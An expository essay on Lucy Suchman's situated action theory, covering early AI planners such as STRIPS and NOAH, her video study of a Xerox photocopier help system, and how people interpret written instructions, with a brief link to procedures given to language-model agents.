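# Plans as resources for action: Suchman's situated action theory and the procedures people give to agents

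## Two accounts of how plans relate to action

The American anthropologist Lucy Suchman developed situated action theory, an account of purposeful behaviour, at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in the early 1980s. It concerns how a plan, meaning a description of a course of action towards some end, relates to what a person does. Many artificial intelligence researchers at that time took plans to be the mechanism that produces purposeful action, and they built machines on that assumption. Suchman held that people make plans, consult them and cite them afterwards, but that plans do not determine what people do. The disagreement matters in practice wherever one party writes a procedure for another to follow, as companies now do for language models.

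Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, begins by comparing two navigators. She takes the comparison from a 1964 article by Thomas Gladwin on how sailors from Truk (now Chuuk, in Micronesia) cross the open sea, quoting a summary by Gerald Berreman, her thesis adviser. The European navigator charts a course from general principles before he leaves and relates every move to it. He works to stay on course, and if something unexpected happens, he must alter the plan before he responds. The Trukese navigator starts with an objective but no charted course. He steers by wind, waves, current, stars, clouds and the sound of the water against the hull. He can point to where he is going at any moment, but he cannot describe his route.

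The contrast simplifies Pacific seamanship. A Penn Museum account of navigation in the Caroline Islands, which include Truk, describes sailing directions that navigators adjust in light of experience. Gladwin himself allowed that the intention to reach a particular island might count as a plan. These points do little to weaken Suchman's use of the example, which does not depend on anyone sailing without plans.

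In *Plans and Situated Actions*, the book that followed her thesis, Suchman (1987) considers three ways to interpret the two sailors. The first is that cultures may teach different ways of acting, so that Europeans learn to reason from principles to cases while the Trukese build up concrete responses over years of voyages. She thinks this risks confusing theory with practice, since people do even the most analytic activity in a particular place with particular materials. The second is that planning may suit some activities or levels of skill, and improvisation others. But crossing from one island to another is plainly goal-directed, and the European relies on his chart however expert he is. She grants that both interpretations contain some truth. Her own is that all purposeful action is situated, however much planning went before it, because nobody can fully anticipate the circumstances,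 which keep changing. In this sense, she concludes, "we all act like the Trukese", even if some of us talk like Europeans.

### The planning model and its early machines

The European navigator represents what Suchman calls the planning model, the view that purposeful action consists of forming a plan and carrying it out, revising the plan when conditions change. In this model, the actor has to find a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to a goal state. James Allen, an AI researcher whose 1984 definition Suchman quotes, describes an action by its prerequisites, its effects and the smaller actions that make it up. A prerequisite, or precondition, must be true before the actor can take the action. For example, a robot has to be next to a box before it can push it.

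The view is much older than computers, and Suchman traces it to traditional philosophies of rational action. Its computational form owes much to the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, who wrote in 1960 that a plan is to an organism essentially what a program is to a computer. They defined a plan as a hierarchy of instructions that controls the order in which the organism performs its operations, and an intention as the unfinished part of a plan that the organism has already begun to execute. We can call this kind of plan a *plan as program*, meaning that it fixes behaviour because something executes its steps as written.

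In a project that began in the mid-1960s, researchers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built such plans into a robot named Shakey. Shakey was meant to find its own way through a series of rooms, avoid obstacles and move objects from one room to another. A program named STRIPS (1971) worked out its plans by searching backwards from the goal. STRIPS picked out actions that would achieve the goal, then treated the preconditions of those actions as subgoals and looked for further actions to achieve them, until the chain reached the robot's initial state.

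Suppose a robot has to move a box into the next room. It can push the box through the doorway if it is beside the box, and it can get beside the box by driving there from where it is now. Reversing the order of these steps gives the plan, which is to drive to the box and then push it through the doorway.

A program that proves theorems or plays a board game is essentially finished once it has a plan, but a robot still has to carry the plan out. The SRI researchers knew that things go wrong in real rooms, so they wrote a second program, PLANEX, to monitor execution. According to Suchman, PLANEX monitored the execution of the plan and not the robot's actual movements. When a step had run, the program treated it as done in the room and updated its *world model*, a stored representation of where Shakey was. It also added a margin of error for each movement to allow for imprecision. The program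 triggered a camera to take a reading of Shakey's actual location only when the accumulated error grew large enough.

Earl Sacerdoti, another SRI researcher, described PLANEX slightly more favorably in 1977, and Suchman quotes him at length. He wrote that the program continuously checked the essential part of the plan against the world model to make sure execution was on track. This check still compared one representation with another. A running estimate of how far the model had drifted determined when the program checked the room itself. If this description is complete, a person who moved a box while Shakey was under way would have changed the room without changing the estimate. Sacerdoti thought the arrangement was almost good enough for Shakey, which had only a small number of possible actions, each with a stated uncertainty, but inadequate even for a robot in a richer setting.

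His own system, NOAH (Nets of Action Hierarchies), put a person in the robot's place. It was part of an SRI project to build a Computer-Based Consultant that would guide an apprentice through a task. NOAH's planner produced a "procedural net", a hierarchy of actions in which only some steps had to come in a fixed order. The monitoring component took the topmost action, gave the apprentice an instruction and asked whether he had completed it. NOAH treated a yes as confirmation that he had understood the instruction and carried it out successfully, and a no as a request for a more detailed instruction. The apprentice could also ask why a task was necessary, and NOAH would list the related tasks. If he reported that he could not do what the instruction required, the system had to find out where its world model differed from the actual situation.

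NOAH was more open to its surroundings than PLANEX, since Sacerdoti accepted that the system could not assume its world model was correct and had to question the user. But its only information about the work came from the apprentice's answers. An apprentice who misread an instruction, did the wrong thing and sincerely answered yes would leave NOAH with a false model and no sign of the error. The photocopier help system that Suchman later studied belongs to the same line of work, since its designer at PARC, Richard Fikes, had co-developed STRIPS.

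None of these researchers assumed that plans always succeed, and the planning model allows for revision. Their dispute with Suchman is about what must come before the next action, not whether people change their plans. In the planning model, an actor must have a revised plan before acting on a change, as the European navigator alters his course before he responds, so some plan prescribes what the actor does at every moment.

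Suchman criticises the literature for failing to separate two claims. The first is that people and researchers can usefully analyse action in terms of goals and plans, and the second is that plans produce the behaviour. The usefulness of the analysis does not show that plans produce behaviour, and she lists several difficulties for anyone who thinks it does. People form intentions that they never act on. They also act intentionally without having planned to, like a driver who brakes when a small child runs in front of the car. A defender of the second claim can answer that the driver formed a plan too fast to notice, but the same answer would make an involuntary reflex count as carrying out a hidden plan, which would erase the distinction between deliberate and involuntary behaviour. A statement of intent also usually contains very little information about the action that follows. Suchman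 thinks this is why talk of intentions is so useful in everyday life, because people can say what they mean to do without having to describe how it will go.

### Situated action

Suchman defines situated actions as "actions taken in the context of particular, concrete circumstances". This definition alone excludes nothing, because every action takes place in particular circumstances. Her more substantive claim is that the course of an action depends in essential ways on its circumstances, so a description written beforehand cannot fully specify it.

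Suchman's approach came from ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology founded by Harold Garfinkel that studies the methods people use to make their everyday conduct intelligible to one another. Ethnomethodologists treat common-sense notions as part of the social life they must describe, rather than as defective scientific theories to be improved, and Suchman treats the plan as one of these notions.

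AI researchers took the idea of a plan from everyday reasoning, made it precise and used it to explain action. Suchman instead starts from action and asks how people produce and use plans in the course of it. She argues that they do this mainly before and after a given action. A plan stated in advance is vague because it has to accommodate circumstances that nobody can foresee. An account given afterwards leaves out the improvisation and keeps what fits the plan. In one of her examples, going to work depends so much on the particular day that people seldom consider alternative courses of action until they are already on their way. In another, a person sometimes realises that a situation is desirable only on encountering it, and then describes everything that led there as having been aimed at it.

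Suchman's thesis is that plans "neither determine the actual course of situated action, nor adequately reconstruct it". She writes that this fact is uninteresting for practical purposes, and that people get on well without noticing it. But it is crucial for a science of practical action, and hence for anyone who designs a machine based on such a science.

Suchman's claim is narrower than readers have often taken it to be. She does not deny that people make plans or say that they would do better without them. Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator* quotes her as saying that "plans are useful in all sorts of ways", but that a person has to actively bring a plan to bear on the circumstances at hand. In *Preface to the Russian Translation*, Suchman (2019) writes that even when everything goes according to plan, carrying the plan out is a situated activity that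 draws on abilities the plan does not and cannot fully specify. She explicitly rejects the subtler misreading that situated action happens only when actions do not go as planned.

In 1987 Suchman called plans "a weak resource for what is primarily ad hoc activity". In the 2019 preface she describes a plan as an artefact that people create as a resource for action, possibly a list or a flow chart, and no longer calls it weak. Someone who read only the earlier sentence could reasonably conclude that she thinks plans contribute little. The later wording allows their contribution to vary with the plan and the work. The name *plan as resource* fits both versions, because in each an actor decides what to do by consulting the plan and interpreting it together with everything else the situation offers.

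### The texts

Suchman joined PARC in 1979. According to Szymanski and Whalen in *Making Work Visible*, she was a research intern in its Office Research Group who had come to write her doctoral thesis. Her committee at the University of California, Berkeley, consisted of two anthropologists, Berreman and John Gumperz, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. She submitted the dissertation in 1984. Its central evidence was video recordings of people struggling with a photocopier. Xerox issued it as a research report in February 1985, and Cambridge University Press published the book in 1987. The book found many more readers in computing and cognitive science than in anthropology, partly because the publisher marketed it as a contribution to computer science. Suchman stayed at PARC for about twenty years and then became a professor at Lancaster University in England.

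The expanded second edition, *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, reprints the 1987 text almost unaltered, with new footnotes and several new chapters, because Suchman thought its argument still held. The literature dates this edition to both 2006 and 2007 because Cambridge University Press lists its publication date as December 2006, while the copyright page is dated 2007.

### Language-model agents

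In the 2019 preface Suchman described the abilities that a plan takes for granted as a "profound, and unsolved, problem for computational machines". Machines that read procedures have changed a good deal since then. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a text, and a language-model agent is one that works on a task by repeatedly calling software tools. A user supplies a request, and the company that runs the agent often supplies a written procedure. The model writes a call to a tool, such as a search of a customer database. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes another call or ends the task. A STRIPS plan consisted of actions with formally stated preconditions that a program could check, whereas an agent's procedure is usually prose, placed in the model's input with the request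 and the tool results. No program executes the procedure's steps as written unless the developers add one for that purpose.

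## The photocopier study: how the help system used a plan, and where it failed

The study began after Xerox customer service managers travelled from Rochester, New York, to PARC to report that buyers of a new photocopier found it "too complicated". Xerox had launched the large, feature-rich copier mainly to hold a place in a market that its competitors threatened. Suchman recalls in the second edition of her book that an advertisement showed a figure in a scientist's white coat and assured readers that they only had to press the green start button. The button was therefore part of the message that customers disputed, not a remedy that the study produced.

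*On rereading. Suchman and Situated Action* (Duguid, 2012) describes the commercial problem behind the complaint. Xerox kept producing more versatile copiers to stay ahead of its rivals, and people found them harder to use. A copier with 100 functions has no advantage over a rival's copier with 50 if customers can manage only the same three or four on each. Longer instructions threatened to overwhelm people, and according to one story, somebody proposed a second set of instructions to explain the first.

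Some of Suchman's colleagues at PARC tried a different solution. They built a prototype "expert help system", a computer attached to the copier to guide people through each job. Suchman wrote her thesis about it.

### How the help system chose its instructions

The writer of a manual has to foresee every difficulty, whereas a human instructor can say little at first, watch what the learner does and add more if it goes badly. In a 1982 dissertation that Suchman cites, Julie Burke compared several ways of teaching people to assemble a toy water pump. She found that whether instructor and learner could respond to each other mattered more than whether the instructor spoke or wrote. The designers at PARC wanted a copier that carried its own instructions, as a manual does, but presented each one only when the user was ready for it.

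Photocopying seemed well suited to this approach. A copier can only do certain jobs, which limits what its user can be trying to achieve. The steps of a job mostly must follow a set order, and a designer can say in advance what counts as doing each one properly.

The user began by filling in a form on a video screen. She indicated whether her original was bound, whether it was on standard paper, how many copies she wanted, and whether to print on both sides, staple or reduce them. The program stored her answers as a job specification and used it to select a plan. It then presented the plan as instructions, one display at a time. The designers reasoned that someone following the instructions was also carrying out the plan, so the program could treat whatever she did next as a step in it.

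The program kept its place in the plan by using sensors to register some physical actions, such as putting documents in a tray or closing a cover, and by registering what the user selected on the screen. A display often contained several instructions, and the designers made sure the last one called for an action the system could detect. For example, the instructions on one display were to place the original face down on the glass and then slide a cover over it. The system could detect the closed cover but not the paper. Once the cover closed, the next display appeared, and the user would take it as confirmation that she had done both steps correctly. If she had put the page face up, she would have found out only from the copies.

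Most of Suchman's examples come from one job, which was to make two-sided copies of a bound document. The copier did this with a recirculating document handler, a device that fed loose sheets automatically and could not take a book. The user therefore had to raise the handler and copy the book page by page on the glass underneath, an arrangement that Xerox called the Bound Document Aid. She then put this single loose copy into the handler to produce the copies she had wanted in the first place. Suchman prints the procedure for copying a page on the glass as the designer specified it to the program:

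| Step | What the system does | What must be true first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets the control panel | |
| 2 | Shows instructions to release and raise the document handler | |
| 3 | Shows instructions to place the original on the glass and close the sliding cover | |
| 4 | Makes the copier ready | |
| 5 | Shows the instruction to press Start | Panel set (if not, step 1); handler raised (if not, step 2); cover closed (if not, step 3); copier ready (if not, step 4) |
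| 6 | Completes the printing | Copier printing (if not, step 5) |

The program started with step 6 rather than step 1, checking whether the copier was printing. If it wasn't, the program went to step 5 and checked the requirements there. For a user who had just finished the form, the first unmet requirement was the control panel, so the program ran step 1.

After every change in the copier's state, the program started again from the end of the plan. With the panel set but the handler still down, it went to step 2 and showed the instruction to raise the handler. Once the user had raised it, the program went to step 3 because the cover was open. When she closed the cover and the copier was ready, all the requirements of step 5 were met, and the program showed the instruction to press Start.

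The designer had already written the steps of the plan, so the program only selected which to show and did not have to search for them as STRIPS did. It had one advantage over Shakey's PLANEX because it consulted sensors after each action. The backward check also let it skip any step whose result was already in place and return to a step if the user undid it.

### How Suchman recorded people using it

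Before she studied the help system, Suchman spent about 20 hours in offices watching new users of the same copier, which then came only with written instructions. The copier's designers could not understand the complaints about it, because even the most complex photocopier is a fairly simple machine. Suchman saw at once that people were confused, but she was equally confused and could not work out what was going wrong just by watching them, so she concluded that she needed video.

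She then persuaded her colleagues to install one of the copiers at PARC and invite co-workers to try it. These scientists and engineers had trouble too. In the second edition, Suchman uses this to reject the obvious explanation that the users lacked technical skill. In her view, they had the ordinary difficulty of making sense of any unfamiliar object. A second series of tapes, which supplied the material for the thesis, showed people, including eminent computer scientists, using the copier with the prototype help system.

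One of Suchman's recordings became famous as "When User Hits Machine". Duguid identifies the two men struggling in it as a senior computational linguist at PARC and Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI. He does not say which series the recording belongs to, so we can't assume it comes from the study of the help system.

Suchman does not report how many sessions she recorded. She chose first-time users because the designers meant the system to explain itself to people who had never seen it. She also thought that beginners' troubles reveal work that practised users do without showing it. She assigned tasks that she had seen cause problems for new users in real offices, then left people alone with the machine.

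Some users worked in pairs, which Suchman encouraged but did not require. Two people sharing a job that either could do alone have to keep telling each other what they think is happening, what they have done and what to try next. Their conversation gave her a record of their reasoning without an interviewer having to ask for it.

She transcribed the tapes in four columns. The first column recorded what the users said and did that the copier could not detect, such as reading aloud, pointing, or looking for a part. The second recorded the actions it could detect. The third recorded what the copier did that the users could see or hear, and the fourth gave the designer's rationale for that response. The two middle columns contain everything that passed between user and machine, while the outer columns contain the interpretation on each side. When a misunderstanding goes unnoticed, the interpretations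 in the outer columns differ even though the middle columns look normal.

Suchman worked this way partly because she was interested in the fleeting circumstances that people rely on when they act but leave out when they describe what they did, so interviews would have missed them. She also distrusted coding schemes drawn up in advance. To explain why, she adapts a philosopher's story about a detective who follows a shopper through a supermarket and lists what he buys. If the detective's task is to find out how people shop, but his form has spaces only for purchases, he will not record how the shopper found them. She thought a controlled experiment would have been premature for a similar reason, because an experimenter has to know which conditions are relevant before varying them. Video at least gave her a record that did not depend on her own analysis and that colleagues could inspect.

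### A job that went well

In the first sequence Suchman analyses, two people are copying a bound document. One reads the instructions aloud and the other carries them out. The reader finds the latch and points to it. Her partner takes hold of it and struggles to lift it "up and to the left", as instructed, because it will not move that way. The reader repeats the phrase. Her partner looks at the picture on the screen, realises that she has to lift the whole document handler, and does so.

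The instruction on the next display is to centre the original over the "registration guide". Neither knows what this is, and they settle on a line beside the glass. They look for the document cover in the wrong place before finding and closing it. The instruction to press Start appears, and they press it.

During this run, the copier detected only that somebody had raised the handler, closed the cover and selected Start. The users did the rest of the work between themselves. Suchman remarks in a footnote that the reader did what the designers had hoped the system would do, breaking the instructions into pieces and timing them to her partner's progress and difficulties. The help system was still useful, since every display that appeared was the right one, but the run is weak evidence that it could coach somebody on its own.

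The backward check worked well when the same two people had to repeat the job. They had discovered that their original was larger than standard paper, so they went back to the form, asked for a reduction and selected "Proceed". The document was still on the glass, with the cover closed. One of them predicted that a little box for starting the copier would appear, because one had appeared before.

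It did, although the program had taken a shorter route. The first time, it had gone through the instructions to raise the handler and close the cover. This time it skipped them because their results were already in place. The closed cover was enough for it to proceed, although it kept no record of what the users had done and could not detect whether anything was on the glass. The users noticed nothing unusual. Suchman counts this as a success, since people expect the same smooth adjustment from each other and seldom remark on it.

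Some apparent successes were accidental. Another user read that she needed the Bound Document Aid, began to ask where it was, and then saw a picture of it appear on the screen. The display had changed because the copier had finished setting its control panel, not in response to her.

### Where the same check failed

The check could also go wrong when people repeated a job. Two users had made a loose master copy of a bound document and used it to make two-sided copies, but the pages came out in the wrong order. The copier could not detect this because it could not read what was printed on a page. The users decided to try again and left the form unchanged, since they were still making two-sided copies of a bound document. So the program started the procedure for bound documents and showed the instruction to raise the handler.

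The users had no need to copy the book again and waited for the system to move on. When it did not, they went back to the form, changed nothing, and returned to the same instruction. One of them then tried to trick the system into treating the step as done by opening and shutting the Bound Document Aid, but it showed the same instruction again. Suchman notes that the trick would have worked if the user had also opened and closed the sliding cover. Eventually the users changed their answer about whether the document was bound from "Yes" to "No", which was now true of the copy in their hands, and the program selected the plan they needed.

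People correct misunderstandings in conversation all the time, and conversation analysts call this *repair*. Suchman takes an example from Richard Frankel's study of medical consultations. A doctor asks whether a patient has ever had palpitations, and the patient replies that her feet do not hurt but sometimes swell. The reply shows the doctor that she has misunderstood the word, so he explains it. The help system could not make this kind of repair, because most of what would have revealed a misunderstanding was in the first column of the transcript.

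One result was what Suchman calls a *false alarm*, in which a user finds evidence of a mistake she has not made. Two people wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. They copied the first page on the glass, and a single sheet came out. The screen now showed the instruction to slide the cover back and remove the original, which suggested that all was well, but the single sheet suggested a mistake. One user pointed out that they should have had five copies, and the other asked what they should do then. They both paused for a long time to study the display.

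The users had done everything correctly. The procedure called for one loose copy of the document before the copier could make several, and an earlier display had explained this in an overview. But the users had not taken it in, and the program could not detect that. The copier was in the state the plan required, so the program presented the next step. Later in the recording, the two users supposed that the copier would make the other four copies by itself, waited eleven seconds, and concluded that they would have to go through the procedure five times. They actually had to lower the document handler, and the instruction to do so was on the screen. Suchman thinks this step looked to them like tidying up after the job.

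In a *garden path*, by contrast, the user makes a mistake and the system's response leads her to think that she has acted correctly. A user wanted four copies of a loose document with several pages. The instruction was to put all of the pages in the document handler. She put in only the first, apparently because she was used to older copiers that took one page at a time, and there is no sign that she read the instruction. In Suchman's four columns, the episode runs roughly as follows:

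| Actions the copier cannot detect | Actions it can detect | What the user sees | Designer's rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| | Puts one page in the handler | The instruction to press Start | The document is loaded |
| Looks for the Start button, which her partner points out on the screen | Selects Start | Four copies, then the instruction to remove the originals | The job is complete |
| Asks whether the copier has made four of the first page | | | |
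| | Takes out the first page | The instruction to remove the copies | The originals are out |
| Looks for an instruction to put in the next page | Puts in the second page | The instruction to remove the originals | There is a document in the handler |

By the end, the user had started on page two while the program was still finishing the job. She read the instruction to remove the original and replied that she had done so and had put in the second page. She was waiting for the copier to print, and the program was waiting for her to empty the handler. Anyone who knew the copier would have understood from her question about the first page what had gone wrong. When she looked at the screen for an answer, she found only a statement that the copies had been made, which was true under both her understanding of the job and the program's plan.

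A designer could have fixed this particular case. The form asked roughly how many images the user wanted to copy, so the program might have compared her answer with the number of sheets in the handler. Suchman accepts that such a test is easy to imagine, but argues that it would only be a substitute for hearing what the user said, and that other misunderstandings of the same kind would be harder to test for.

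The most persistent trouble in the recordings came from the words "document cover", which referred to the sliding cover over the glass. More than one pair of users closed the whole document handler instead. Because the handler was now down, the backward check returned to step 2 and the program showed the instruction to raise it. Users who raised the handler and then closed it again ended up in a loop.

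The instruction was correct for the copier's state each time, but it misled people because they interpreted it as they would a person's reply. At first they took the new display to mean that they had done the last step correctly and could go on. When they recognised an instruction that they had already followed, they had to decide whether they were being asked to repeat the action or told that they had done it wrong. One user first decided that the copier would carry on by itself, and later that her document must be badly placed on the glass. Her partner finally noticed that the instruction was to *slide* the cover, and found something that would slide.

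All of these episodes happened because the designers linked each instruction to conditions that the copier could detect, regardless of how those conditions had come about. The program could therefore skip finished steps in the repeated job without any record of the first attempt, but it also treated one page in the handler as a complete document and directed people with a finished master copy to begin making one. Suchman concludes that the system's insensitivity to particular circumstances was both its main resource and its basic limitation. More sensors would have let the designers distinguish more situations, but only those they had thought of.

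### What the recordings can support

The evidence is strongest on how the failures happened. For each one, Suchman shows what the copier registered and which rule produced the response, so a reader can follow the program's part without relying on her interpretation. The evidence about what the users believed is weaker, because she infers it from what they said and did. The inference is most convincing where a user stated the belief aloud, as in the question about the first page. People also talk partly to keep a collaboration going, and Suchman chose not to analyse that side of the users' conversation.

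Her recordings cannot show how often such failures occurred, because she selected tasks that gave people trouble and does not give completion times or error rates. The thesis also has no comparison condition, so readers cannot tell whether people did better with this help system than they would have with printed instructions or a different help system. The earlier tapes might have supplied a rough comparison, but Suchman did not use them that way. All the evidence comes from a single copier. Its odd two-stage procedure for bound documents caused several of the problems, but not the garden path, which happened in a much simpler job.

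The reliance on beginners also limits the findings. Suchman says that part of becoming proficient was learning that the system responded only to actions, never to statements. Someone who copied books every day would presumably have stopped closing the wrong cover within a week. In the second edition, Suchman calls the work "a kind of uncontrolled laboratory inquiry" and says it is best understood as a study of how people follow instructions, not of how they operate machines amid the demands of ordinary work.

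Suchman was also not a neutral observer. In the preface to the thesis, she says that she examined the planning model in light of an alternative to which she was already committed. The designers were her colleagues, and Suchman (2021), in *Talk with Machines, Redux*, describes her fieldwork as a critical but constructive engagement with projects at the research centre. This closeness probably helped her reconstruct the designers' reasoning, but she may still have chosen the sequences that best suited her argument.

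A more basic difficulty is that the recordings alone do not establish Suchman's stronger conclusion, that plans do not determine action. For that she needs the theoretical argument that accompanies the study. The woman on the garden path seems to have had a plan of her own, to copy each page in turn, and it explains her behaviour rather well. A defender of the planning model could say that the program attributed the wrong plan to her, and that a better program would have recognised the right one. The recordings do not rule this out, though they do show that this system could not discover the difference between its plan and hers, and that the users in the successful run had to do a great deal that no instruction mentioned.

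### Suchman's conclusions for designers

Suchman distinguishes two ways to make a machine respond appropriately. A designer can predict what the user will do and prepare a response to each predicted action, or can keep prepared sequences to a minimum and make the machine as sensitive as possible to what the user actually does. The designers at PARC used prediction to make the machine seem sensitive to the user's actions. Suchman saw obstacles to both approaches, because designers cannot predict everything users will do, and a machine that detects very little of what they do has little to respond to.

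In the conclusion of the thesis, Suchman says that the designer's task is to find alternatives to the resources that people use with each other. The most plausible is to give the machine a description of the situation in place of access to it, and leave the user to cope with any mismatch. She does not object to this in itself, but she complains that designers tend to treat the description as if it were the action, and so assume that the two fit when they ought to investigate whether they do.

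*Conclusion to the 1st Edition* (2006), the closing chapter of the 1987 book as reprinted in the second edition, extends the criticism to cognitive science generally, where conditions that a researcher has specified in advance and attached to particular actions replace a moment-by-moment assessment of what matters. Looking back, Suchman modestly describes the chapter's contribution to design as a gesture towards alternative directions for interfaces. She is more definite that companies should stop promising self-explanatory machines. However good the interface or the instructions, people who meet a new machine will still have to work out what it is and what they need to do with it, so she doubts that any seller can honestly make that promise. Firms that buy new equipment should expect to spend time and money at first while their staff learn to fit it into their work.

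## Why instructions leave out the work of following them, and what plans are good for

Suchman's doubt about self-explanatory machines rests on a general argument about instructions, which applies to recipes and tax forms as well as copiers. An instruction refers to objects and actions in general terms, because its author writes for people and occasions she will never see. The person following it has to work out which objects in front of him the author meant and which movements would count as the action. An additional instruction explaining how to do this would also use general terms, and the reader would have to work out what those refer to. Suchman concludes that trying to write instructions exhaustive enough to guarantee one interpretation misconceives the task.

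### How words depend on the occasion

Linguists call an expression *indexical* when its meaning depends on the circumstances of its use, as with words like "I", "here" and "now". John Gumperz, an anthropologist on Suchman's thesis committee, recorded an exchange that shows how strong this dependence can be. A secretary in a small office asks another whether she will be here for ten minutes. The other tells her to take her break, and to take longer if she wants.

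"Here" means this office only because the speaker is in it. But the second secretary also understood that her colleague wanted a break and was asking her to stay in the meantime, though her colleague said neither. Suchman follows Garfinkel and the sociologist Harvey Sacks in treating all language in use as indexical in this broader sense. A sentence has a conventional meaning, but what a speaker means by it also depends on the situation.

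Gumperz considers whether the second secretary could interpret the question by following a rule, such as that when a secretary asks a co-worker around break time about her plans for the usual break period, the co-worker should take it as a request to go on a break. He objects that such rules are neither general enough to cover many situations nor specific enough to predict what people will say. The listener would also have to judge whether the rule applied, because the same question at the same hour could be a request to sign for a parcel if a courier were due.

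According to Suchman, each instruction also relies on an unspoken "etcetera" that the reader fills in from the situation. Garfinkel thought it was a mistake to see this as a defect. He compared people who complain about it to someone who wants a building's walls removed to get a better view of what keeps the roof up.

### Trying to write down the rest

Several researchers in AI and cognitive science treated what instructions leave out as shared knowledge that somebody patient enough could write down. Suchman observes that the resulting lists are always partial, though the researchers write as if they could finish them with more time and space. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed in 1977 that people store a *script* for each kind of familiar situation, such as eating in a restaurant or going to a birthday party. A script contains the normal sequence of actions, the usual obstacles and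 errors, and their remedies. Margaret Boden had earlier listed what a person needs to know to buy bread, including which bakers are open that day, how the local streets run, and how customers and shopkeepers behave towards each other.

Garfinkel gave his students an exercise that bears on whether anyone could finish such a list. He asked them to report a simple conversation by writing on the left side of a page what the speakers had said, and on the right what they had understood each other to be talking about. Many asked how much he wanted. As he demanded more accuracy and clarity, the work became more laborious. Finally he told them to assume he would know what the conversation was about only from reading literally what they wrote. They gave up and complained that the task was impossible.

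Suchman does not think the students gave up too soon. Each explanation they wrote introduced more that needed explaining, so they were producing new material when they had expected to copy out what was already in their heads. She supports this with an example from Dreyfus. A man who dashes out of his office does not consciously think that the floor continues beyond the door. If somebody stops him and asks whether he believed it did, he will say yes, but it became a belief only when he was asked.

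The exercise is suggestive, but Garfinkel's last condition was very strict. No ordinary reader relies only on what is literally on the page, and the people in the original conversations had understood each other in a few words. The students' failure shows that they could not write a description that didn't depend on its reader, but they might still have been able to write one good enough for a particular reader.

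Suchman thinks that if the only problem were the amount to write down, it would be a practical one that researchers could eventually solve. The harder problem is deciding what to include for a given occasion. Researchers had found no rules for this that did not depend on further ad hoc judgments. Her argument does not settle whether a program could make those judgments. The cognitive scientists Vera and Simon, in *Situated Action*, deny that situated action and symbolic systems are opposed.

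### Children following instructions

Adults usually fill the gaps in an instruction without noticing, which makes this work hard to study. In *Following instructions*, Amerine and Bilmes (1988) studied people who were still learning to do it. They examined videotapes of third-grade children, most of whom would have been eight or nine, doing science experiments in class from a commercial teaching programme. Suchman had drawn on an earlier version of the study in her thesis.

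In one experiment, children were instructed to push a napkin into the bottom of a plastic tumbler, turn it upside down and plunge it straight down into a bowl of water. After a second or two they were to lift the tumbler straight out, and the napkin would still be dry. Several tipped the tumbler under the water and got the napkin wet.

The children may not have disobeyed. People say that a ball flew straight even if it was spinning, so a tumbler could travel straight up while tilting. An adult knows that tilting the tumbler will let water in, and so takes "straight" to rule out tilting. But the instruction sheet didn't explain what would happen if the tumbler tipped. Some of the children also had a sensible reason to tip it, because the napkin kept falling out and they were trying to hold it in.

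To interpret the word correctly, the children needed some idea of how the action would produce the result. They were supposed to get this idea from the experiment, but they could not reliably do the experiment without it.

The sheet also specified details that made no difference. Amerine and Bilmes point out that a soup can with a rag in it, pushed into a bathtub of orange juice, would have worked as well as the tumbler. A competent adult can tell that the size of the tumbler is unimportant and the angle is crucial, though the instructions give both the same emphasis.

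No one writing instructions could list everything that does not matter, as the children's "lucky pan" shows. Two equivalent pans of water stood on a table so that the class could try the experiment in pairs. In one trial, a child failed at one pan while another succeeded at the other. Classmates then urged a child to use the second pan because it was "luckier", and that child succeeded too. The next two children both rushed for it. The one who lost the race had to use the "unlucky" pan and succeeded anyway, but the children still thought it unlucky. In the following pair, the second child waited until the lucky pan was free, and nobody used the other one again.

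During another experiment, a girl could not make a slip of paper rise by blowing across the top of it, and a classmate suggested that she was holding it in the wrong hand. Amerine and Bilmes do not regard such ideas as illogical, since the hand a child uses does matter when he is learning to hit a ball. The children were looking for differences that might explain the results, but did not yet know which kinds were relevant to air and water.

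The study does not report how many children took part or how often they failed, and it does not compare them with adults doing the same experiments. It shows that following instructions takes competence the instructions don't supply, but not what that competence consists of. A supporter of the planning model could say that an adult simply has a longer plan, with a step about not tipping the tumbler.

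An author who had watched the class could add "without tipping it", which would probably keep many of the napkins dry. But she would still be relying on readers to know what counts as tipping, and she would know to add the phrase only because she had seen these readers go wrong. Any particular gap may be easy to fill, but Suchman argues that filling it leaves others, so instructions are only ever complete enough for readers of a certain kind. In practice, an author can stop when her readers stop making mistakes that matter.

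### The shopping list

Suchman used a story about a shopper and a detective to explain her research methods, and the story also shows what a plan leaves out. It comes from John Searle, who credits it to Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list that reads beans, butter, bacon and bread, while a detective records what he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but they have different functions. If the detective finds that the man bought pork chops and not bacon, he can correct his list by crossing out "bacon", but the shopper can't fix his mistake by changing his list when he gets home.

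The shopper's list therefore sets a standard for his actions. But it leaves out where the bacon is, which aisle to visit first and how to choose between brands. As Suchman puts it, the list specifies how the shopping should turn out and does not describe the activity of shopping.

A written procedure is more like a shopping list than it may seem, even though it lists steps and a shopping list names only the things to buy. The step "Lift the tumbler straight out" also specifies a result, on a smaller scale, and the child still has to manage the lifting.

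The list is still useful. The shopper can consult it to decide what to look for next and to know when he has finished, and he can cite it later to explain his purchases. Suchman finds that plans in general serve similar purposes before, during and after the action.

### What people do with plans

A plan can orient a person before they act. Suchman's example in her 1987 book is a canoeist who studies a set of rapids and plans a way down. In a passage that *Lessons from Lucy Suchman* reproduces, she writes that the plan's purpose is to help the canoeist "obtain the best possible position from which to use those embodied skills", not to get the canoe through the rapids. The individual strokes will depend on the water. But the plan could still determine whether the canoeist succeeds, because one who enters on the wrong side may face a rock that no amount of skill will avoid.

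In the thesis, Suchman compares plans to maps. A mapmaker can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will have it in front of him, and a plan can be brief for the same reason. She thinks vagueness suits plans, and complains that cognitive scientists treat it as a fault to remedy. But her defence only works if the person acting can see the circumstances and knows how to respond. The children with the tumbler could see the water but lacked the knowledge they needed to interpret the word "straight".

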